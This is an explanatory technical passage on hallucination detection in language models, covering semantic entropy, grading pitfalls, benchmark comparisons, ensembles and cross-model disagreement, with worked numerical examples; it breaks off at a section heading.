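Suppose a model writes that a chemist was born in 1931, and the probabilities that five further answers contradict this are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The sentence's score is their average, 0.70. If the next sentence, about where she taught, scores 0.10, the user knows to check the birth year first. A program can also score the whole answer by its riskiest sentence, as *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does in a benchmark that compares 16 detectors.

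### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues calculate it in four steps in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

The program first samples several answers to the question (ten in the main experiments) at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly each token is drawn, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable token. The program also generates one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which represents the model's actual answer and is the only one judged right or wrong.

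The second step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test when the question is about the capital of France. "In March 1931" entails "in 1931", but not the reverse, so those two answers go into separate groups. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 to test for entailment.

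The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and scales the totals so that they sum to one. Finally, it computes the entropy of these group probabilities *P*(*c*):

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the sampled answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Grouping them by meaning gives totals of 0.7 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon, which become 0.875 and 0.125 when scaled to sum to 1, so the semantic entropy is 0.38 nats. Treating the three wordings as separate outcomes would give 0.90 nats.

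In practice, Farquhar and colleagues weight each answer by a probability based on its average log probability per token, so that long answers do not get tiny weights. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. They also offer a simpler, *discrete* version of the method for models whose probabilities are unavailable, in which *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*.

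One of their example questions is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is a mutant called KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes answer G12D. If seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein, the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats.

The entropy over the meanings of ten answers ranges from zero, when all ten mean the same thing, to 2.30 nats, when all ten mean different things. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero whether they are all right or all wrong.

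The entropy applies to the question as a whole, so in this example a user who receives G12C and a user who receives G12D see the same score of 0.80. SelfCheckGPT would rate the G12D answer as riskier because most of the other answers contradict it.

### Tests on short answers

The *Nature* study tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team used 400 test questions from each of five collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). It withheld the passages that accompany some questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

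The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.687 |

The P(True) method prompts a model with its sampled answers and the question of whether its best answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". The prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples, so P(True), unlike semantic entropy, needs some labelled data.

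Grouping answers by meaning accounts for the gain of about 0.10 over ordinary entropy. Semantic entropy's averages also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's much larger models.

Semantic entropy also did best at selective answering, with the highest accuracy averaged over all rates of withholding answers. Its discrete version did about as well.

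Some false alarms came from how the program grouped answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model gave 1998 in one sampled answer and 1 October 1998 in two. The answers do not conflict, but the year does not entail the date, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, and a second sample may include different ones. For example, a biography's next sentence might describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. The meanings then differ even if the model can reliably state both facts, so Farquhar and colleagues test each claim separately.

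A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions. If the three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, including the claim raises the entropy from zero to 0.56 nats, because the answers form groups of three and one.

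The team applied discrete semantic entropy to GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave the best accuracy until the user withheld the riskiest 20% of claims, after which P(True) was slightly better.

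Most of the method's errors came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates three answers to each of six questions, or 18 new answers per claim and 2,700 for this small test.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data, systematic reasoning mistakes, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. Their test counted all wrong answers, including these, so they regard the AUROC of 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations alone.

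They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in theory recognise other errors. This is weak evidence, since the classifier may have been poor. Better trained classifiers clearly beat semantic entropy in OpenHalDet.

Li, Dai and Li (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They had Llama 3 8B answer SQuAD questions ten times each, and for about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share with zero semantic entropy must be at least as high, because differently worded answers can also have the same meaning.

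Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found much higher shares in *From Tokens to Semantics*. On seven sets of questions, all sampled answers fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of hallucinations, depending on the set. The 99% figure came from summaries of invented financial texts, with many similar names and nearby figures. It may be too high, because the team grouped answers by embedding similarity rather than entailment. Two sentences that differ only in one figure can have very similar embeddings, so this method may group contradictory answers together.

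Agreement among ten answers also does not mean that the model would always answer the same way. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the chance that ten samples all contain it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, the chance is about 35%. More samples would reveal some of these errors, but not those that the model makes every time.

A model's answers can also vary because a question has several right answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on a criminal trial jury, where accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction. This variation reflects aleatoric uncertainty, which semantic entropy does not separate from epistemic uncertainty.

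### How grading inflated the scores

Researchers must decide which answers are wrong before they can calculate an AUROC. Many studies did this with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries that counts the words a text and a reference share in the same order. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that match and *R* is the share of the reference's words that match, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

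Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so *P* is 1/6, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.29, and the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model replies "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts this wrong answer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how this affects detectors. Three people each judged 200 answers from Mistral 7B. They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, and 74% of those labelled by GPT-4o mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference. The researchers chose many of the answers because ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed about them, so both would probably do better on a random sample.

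They then scored the same detectors under both graders. The table shows AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. EigenScore and effective rank both measure how spread out a model's activations are.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
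| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

EigenScore beat semantic entropy on both models when ROUGE-L graded the answers, but lost to it on both when GPT-4o mini was the grader. Perplexity's score on Mistral's NQ-Open answers fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

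Answer length explains part of the inflation. ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong regardless of content, so a detector that responds only to length appears accurate when judged against ROUGE-L labels. In one test, repeating the sentences of each answer raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

Answers that the better grader marked wrong also tended to be longer, so Janiak and colleagues tested length as a detector. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of the sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. On Mistral, average length beat every detector in the comparison except semantic entropy.

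These results do not show that semantic entropy merely measures length. It correlated with length (0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral), but so will any successful detector if wrong answers are longer. A new detector should still have to beat the length baseline, which does not require analysing what the answers mean. The criticism of ROUGE-L does not apply to the main figures in the *Nature* study, for which GPT-4 graded the answers.

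### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, tests 16 detectors on the same model outputs with the same grader, GPT-4o mini. Its 17 collections cover summaries, mathematics, computer code and the use of software tools as well as short questions. The table shows the average AUROC over all 17 collections for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
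|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT (similarity) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Asking the model if its answer is right | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIND, a classifier trained on activations | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Comparing samples gave no consistent advantage over perplexity, which needs only one answer. The trained classifier did best on all four models but still ranked about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Results also varied greatly by task. For example, SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version reached 0.92 on Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers but only 0.53 on its answers to science problems.

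Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the earlier studies, only partly because the tasks were harder. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.71 in OpenHalDet and 0.83 in tests by Janiak and colleagues, who used the same grader. OpenHalDet takes five samples instead of ten, uses a different entailment model, and leaves out refusals, which Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations.

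On school arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.50, no better than chance. With the same five samples, SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version scored 0.79 and a simple measure of shared wording scored 0.77, so the samples did contain useful information.

One possible cause is the weighting. Li, Fang and colleagues weight each sample by its likelihood and mention no correction for length in this step. If two contradictory answers of 50 tokens each have average log probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4 per token, their totals are −10 and −20. The first answer then gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, and the entropy is close to zero. Using the averages instead would give weights of 55% and 45% and an entropy of 0.69 nats. OpenHalDet's figures are therefore poor evidence against semantic entropy as the *Nature* study defined it.

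The benchmark also overstates the performance of weak detectors. It uses the test data to choose whether a high or a low score should indicate a hallucination, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.45 is reported as having 0.55. Some of its test sets are very small. With 33 programming answers from Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% interval for the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version ran from 0.31 to 0.76.

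### What sampling costs

In OpenHalDet's timing test, perplexity took 4.5 seconds for 100 questions and semantic entropy took 444, about 100 times as long. Generating the five extra answers accounted for nearly all of the difference. SelfCheckGPT took about as long as semantic entropy. The ratio depends on the hardware and on how the program batches its work, but every method that samples needs extra computation to generate the additional text.

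Grouping the answers by meaning requires further computation. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all have different meanings. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions, so the totals are 18 and 90 checks. These take little computation with a small entailment model but may take much more with a large language model.

A developer could save money by sampling several answers only when a signal that takes little compute, such as perplexity, is inconclusive. Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer, so they don't need several samples at the time of use.

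### Training a model to vary its answers

Sampling reveals little about a model's uncertainty if the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Instruction-tuned models can give answers that vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it can also make the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly.

Li, Dai and Li instead train the model to vary its wording. In their first method, each training question comes with several differently worded versions of the correct answer. Their second method uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour one over the other. The favoured output lists varied wordings of the correct answer, and the other lists near-identical ones.

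Both methods teach the model to vary the wording of its answers, not their meaning. Rewording should preserve the content of an answer the model has learned, but tend to change the content of a guess. The results support this. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers on NQ-Open, training with varied answers reduced the share of hallucinations that also passed from 33.7% to 19.0%. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

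Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were each tested on three collections of questions. The table gives the average AUROC of semantic entropy over these nine combinations, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary, with one answer per question | 0.736 |
| Varied answers | 0.749 |
| DPO | 0.746 |
| Varied answers, then DPO | 0.761 |

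Ordinary training produced about half of the largest gain, so variety explains only the rest. The combined method also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, which complicates the comparison because the additional errors may be easier to detect. DPO alone improved detection and kept accuracy about the same or slightly higher on all three collections.

Both methods require access to the model's weights. Developers can use them, but customers of a closed model cannot.

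### Adding token evidence from the same samples

Token probabilities can reveal an alternative that the samples miss. Suppose a model gives "2021" a probability of 90% and "2022" a probability of 10% at the token that decides the answer. If we draw ten samples, all of them will be "2021" in about 35% of cases, giving a semantic entropy of zero, but the entropy at that token is 0.33 nats whichever answers are sampled.

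Pawar and colleagues combine the two sources of evidence. Their simplest score, TopK, uses the same samples as semantic entropy:

TopK = mean of *Hᵢ* + variance of *ℓᵢ*.

Here *Hᵢ* is the average token entropy in answer *i*, calculated from the few most probable candidates for each token, and *ℓᵢ* is the average log probability of the tokens the model chose. The variance is high if the model is much more confident in some of its answers than in others.

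The team also tested *von Neumann entropy*, a version of semantic entropy that uses the degree of similarity between every pair of answers instead of dividing answers into groups. For two answers with similarity *s*, it is the entropy of the probabilities (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. At a similarity of 0.9, this is 0.20 nats, whereas merging all answers with a similarity above 0.85 into one group would give zero.

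The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models in the study.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
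| Regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the seven sets. On the financial summaries and the cheques, von Neumann entropy did far better with the same samples, so the answers varied, but semantic entropy's grouping had discarded the differences. On the finance and law questions and SQuAD, von Neumann entropy helped much less, which suggests that GPT-5.4's answers there differed little in ways that help detect errors.

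TopK beat semantic entropy on every set, even though OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token. With one candidate, *Hᵢ* is always zero, so the whole score came from the variance in confidence. In another test on the finance and law questions, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised TopK's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

If a developer has labelled examples from the intended task, a classifier can learn how to weigh the two kinds of evidence. The team's best such classifier had the highest AUROC, alone or tied, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and question set, and was within 0.05 of the highest in 20. The sets contained only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every set the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

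Checking token probabilities still misses many repeated errors. Depending on the question set, 21% to 56% of hallucinations whose samples all fell into one group had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer. In those cases the model repeated a wrong answer and gave its tokens high probabilities. A different model may not make the same error, so comparing answers across models can expose some mistakes that repeated sampling cannot.

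## Comparing answers from several models

Comparing models helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. Separately trained networks should do so where data are thin. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network fits its examples. Networks must give nearly the same output where examples are plentiful, but where there are none, each network's output depends partly on its random start. WAIC, the score that penalises disagreement between density models, relies on the same idea.

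*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a simple way to build an ensemble. A developer trains about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order, and averages their predicted probabilities. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, an older way to make networks differ, made the results worse, probably because each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct examples.

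In one test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, which they could only mislabel as digits. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of the averaged prediction stayed low for digits but rose for letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. An unfamiliar input can therefore escape detection if it resembles a familiar one. Ensembles were also more accurate than single networks. On ImageNet photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only slightly further, to 18.7%, with ten.

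### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits into the models' average entropy and their disagreement, which the last term of this formula measures directly:

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σ KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*).

Here *M* is the number of models, *p*ₘ is the prediction of model *m*, and *p̄* is the average prediction. KL(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). It measures how much *p* differs from *q* and is zero only when they are the same. The last term equals the mutual information.

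The table applies the formula to two models that answer a yes-or-no question, with entropies in nats.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The first two rows show the extremes, where the uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the models or is entirely shared by them. In the third, most of the uncertainty lies within the models, and only 0.10 nats comes from their disagreement.

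Nobody can calculate these sums exactly for text, because they run over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹² possible texts of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore calculate the formula's terms one token at a time and average them over the text. At each step, every model receives the same prompt and preceding tokens and outputs its probabilities for the next token.

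This only approximates the models' disagreement over whole texts, because the earlier tokens come from the ensemble, whereas the exact formula needs texts from each model separately. Malinin and Gales therefore propose *reverse mutual information*, which they can estimate properly from the ensemble's own texts. It swaps the two distributions and averages KL(*p̄* ‖ *p*ₘ) over the models. Unlike ordinary mutual information, which cannot exceed ln *M*, it has no upper limit, and it becomes very large if one model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the others.

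Ten English-to-German translation models, trained from different random starts, were given unsuitable input. The table gives AUROCs for how well two measures distinguished this input from ordinary English news sentences.

| Input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| English with the words shuffled | 0.827 | 0.965 |
| German | 0.349 | 0.892 |
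| French | 0.217 | 0.796 |

The models tended to copy French and German sentences instead of translating them, and did so with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for this input than for ordinary English, but disagreement between the models still indicated a problem.

Disagreement between models was worse than total uncertainty at identifying poor translations of ordinary English. On a scale from 0% for a useless ranking to 100% for a perfect one, reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, scored 28.9% and total uncertainty scored 45.8%. Disagreement is better suited to detecting unfamiliar input, much as distance was in Ren and colleagues' tests of summaries and translations.

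Training ten models takes ten times the computation of training one. That can be manageable for a translation system, but it is impractical for a large language model. Customers who can only send prompts to a provider's model cannot train copies of it.

### Using models that already exist

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) avoids this drawback by comparing a model's answers with those of similar models from other companies. The comparison is meant to catch errors that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy and other self-consistency measures miss. The method needs only the text of the answers.

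The program collects several answers from the target model and several from each of the other models. It converts each answer into an embedding and measures the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It then calculates

AU = 1 − (average similarity among the target's own answers),

TU = 1 − (average similarity between the target's answers and the other models' answers),

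EU = TU − AU.

Suppose a model always gives the same wrong date, so the similarity among its own answers is 1, and their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4. Its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is then 0, its epistemic uncertainty (EU) is 0.6 and its total uncertainty (TU) is 0.6. For a second model, whose answers vary, the two similarities might be 0.7 and 0.6, giving an AU of 0.3, an EU of 0.1 and a TU of 0.4. Self-consistency alone would rate the second model's answer as riskier, but TU correctly rates the repeated error as riskier.

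Adding EU to AU cancels the target's self-similarity, so the total score measures how far the target's answers are from the other models' answers. Unlike mutual information, EU can be negative. This happens when a model's answers resemble the other models' answers more than they resemble one another.

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Hamidieh and colleagues took the first 100 prompts from each of ten collections, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded the answers. To keep the comparison fair, they calculated self-consistency (AU) using ten answers from the target model, and the total score using two answers from each of the five models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

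| Task | Self-consistency | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Conversations about a passage (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Google searches (NQ-Open) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
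| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Questions about scientific papers (QASPER) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The total score had the higher average on all ten tasks, but two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and translation, are based on very few errors. Each model got three to nine of its 100 answers wrong on those tasks. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model made 29 to 42 errors.

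Other results support the method's main purpose. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers had clearly higher EU than right ones. In a separate TriviaQA test, collecting 20 answers from the target model instead of five raised the average AUROC of self-consistency only from 0.74 to 0.77, while collecting one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89.

Its effect on selective answering was smaller. When a user withheld the riskiest 20% of HotpotQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the total score and 66.2% with self-consistency. For TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%. On questions about arithmetic and common misconceptions, the total score did slightly worse than self-consistency.

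The method works best when a question has one right answer that different models phrase similarly. If there are several good answers, models can disagree even though each is right. They can also disagree because the target is better than the others. On arithmetic, where Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, the total score had an AUROC of 0.63 for it, compared with 0.73 for self-consistency. One likely reason is that weaker models contradicted its correct answers. On TriviaQA, however, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still improved error detection for a model with 32 billion.

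The similarity measure also matters. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced embeddings with an entailment model on TriviaQA, the total score's average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while self-consistency's barely changed. This fits the earlier finding that two answers can have nearly the same embedding when they differ only in a name or date.

The gains extended to two closed models on SimpleQA. The AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the result for Claude was still close to chance.

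Two or three models gave much of the benefit. On a single graphics processor, the five-model version took 392 seconds, compared with 244 for the self-consistency version, mainly because the program had to load each of the five models in turn. With five processors working in parallel, it took about 78 seconds.

In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried more complex ways to choose the group of models, but that using models from different companies worked best. Copies of the target model with random noise added to their weights gave smaller gains. However, models from different companies can still share sources and training methods, and therefore errors.

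### How often models share errors

If five models each err on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, all five will err on 0.2⁵ of questions, or about 0.03%. Even then, they might give different wrong answers, so unanimous agreement would be almost conclusive evidence that an answer is right.

Shared causes of error make this far less certain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes them with a simple formula. On each question, model *j* has a score

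*Z*ⱼ = √*ρ* · *U* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ξ*ⱼ,

where *U* is a random number common to all models and *ξ*ⱼ is a random number specific to model *j*. Both follow a standard bell curve, and the model errs if its score is beyond a threshold. At *ρ* = 0 the errors are independent. At *ρ* = 0.5, with each model still wrong on 20% of questions, all five err on about 2.4%, or 75 times as many as under independence. Adding more models averages out the *ξ*ⱼ but leaves *U* in place.

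In practice, different models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models that had both answered a question wrongly had chosen the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
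|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models could agree on a plausible wrong option even if they shared no training data. For error detection, the cause of the agreement makes little difference, because a shared wrong answer still looks like confirmation.

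Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

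A small correlation between pairs can greatly reduce the value of a large group. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one.

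Agreement among the models still helped predict whether an answer was right. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them, or 91%. On the other 681 items, the majority answer was right only about 63% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the 9% error rate for unanimous answers could be lower on clear-cut questions.

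More recent tests have found shared errors in other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which require a rough estimate of a quantity, not a choice among options. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

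Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning when voting performs poorly. The best of the 15 models was wrong on 9.5% of the legal questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. In about 83% of the best model's errors, therefore, another model gave the right answer, and a comparison would have revealed the conflict. But a user who flagged every answer that any of the other 14 models contradicted would also flag many correct answers.

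### Why larger models may disagree less

Disagreement can also shrink as models grow, even if they contain no more information about the question. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrates this by dividing many separately trained networks into groups and averaging the predictions within each group. If the networks' probabilities for "yes" on an unfamiliar input have a standard deviation of 0.4, the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of only 0.4/√16, or 0.1, even though the individual networks disagree as much as before.

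The entropy formula splits the total disagreement among the networks into the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. As the groups grow, more of the total falls within them, and comparing group averages misses that part. Kirsch tested this with 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. As the groups grew from one network to 12, the disagreement between them about house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell modestly.

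Kirsch suggests that a single large network may behave like an ensemble because it averages the outputs of many internal parts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, ensembles of ten wider networks disagreed less than ensembles of ten narrower ones, although their accuracy was similar. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by selecting different parts of its weights. These smaller networks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This fits the explanation but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove it.

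A threshold set on small models could therefore miss errors in larger ones, because the same lack of knowledge would produce a lower disagreement score. A developer could avoid this by setting a new threshold for each model, since the scores may still rank inputs just as well. In the digits experiment, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothes rose slightly with width, even as the gap between the average scores narrowed. Kirsch's experiments used small networks and image classifiers, so it is an open question whether the same thing happens in large language models.

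### What more diverse models can repair

Comparing answers from different models is most useful for exposing errors that arise by chance or come from one company's data. For example, a model whose training data rarely mentions an obscure chemist's birthday may repeatedly give the same wrong date. Another company's model is unlikely to give that date too, so a comparison is likely to expose the error. If both models learned the date from the same mistaken web page, however, they will probably agree on it.

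Choosing models from different families also avoids counting near-copies as independent evidence. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines this problem in models that answer questions about images. If eight models from one family had an error correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent models, but an ordinary vote would count them as eight. The proposed remedy is to weight families instead of individual models. This can fail if some families are wrong more often than right, because their votes then gain influence.

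The benefit of mixing model families varies. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. On the Fermi questions, models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that a different network architecture may not be enough to make errors diverge. A developer should therefore measure shared errors on the intended task before assuming that models with different names make independent errors.

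Adding more models soon helps very little. In Kohli's test, five models were equivalent to an average of 1.96 independent ones, and all nine were equivalent to 2.18. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and the accuracy independent models would achieve, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

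*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves under a similar shared-error model that the error rate of a majority vote has a minimum above zero, however many models vote. Li and Hai fitted a more flexible version to 174,384 votes by 28 language models and used it to predict how well groups of models would do on new questions. Its predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the groups' results, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

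When several models find the same question hard, a vote among them is more likely to pick the right answer if their wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers can differ in this way in open-ended reasoning, where there are many ways to go wrong. If three of seven models reach the right answer and the other four reach four different wrong ones, the right answer still has the most votes. The disagreement also gives the user a reason to check the answer.

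When models give the same false answer, comparing their answers does not reveal the error. A document can supply evidence that the models lack, and a detector trained on labelled examples of past errors can recognise signs other than disagreement.

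## Detectors trained on labelled errors

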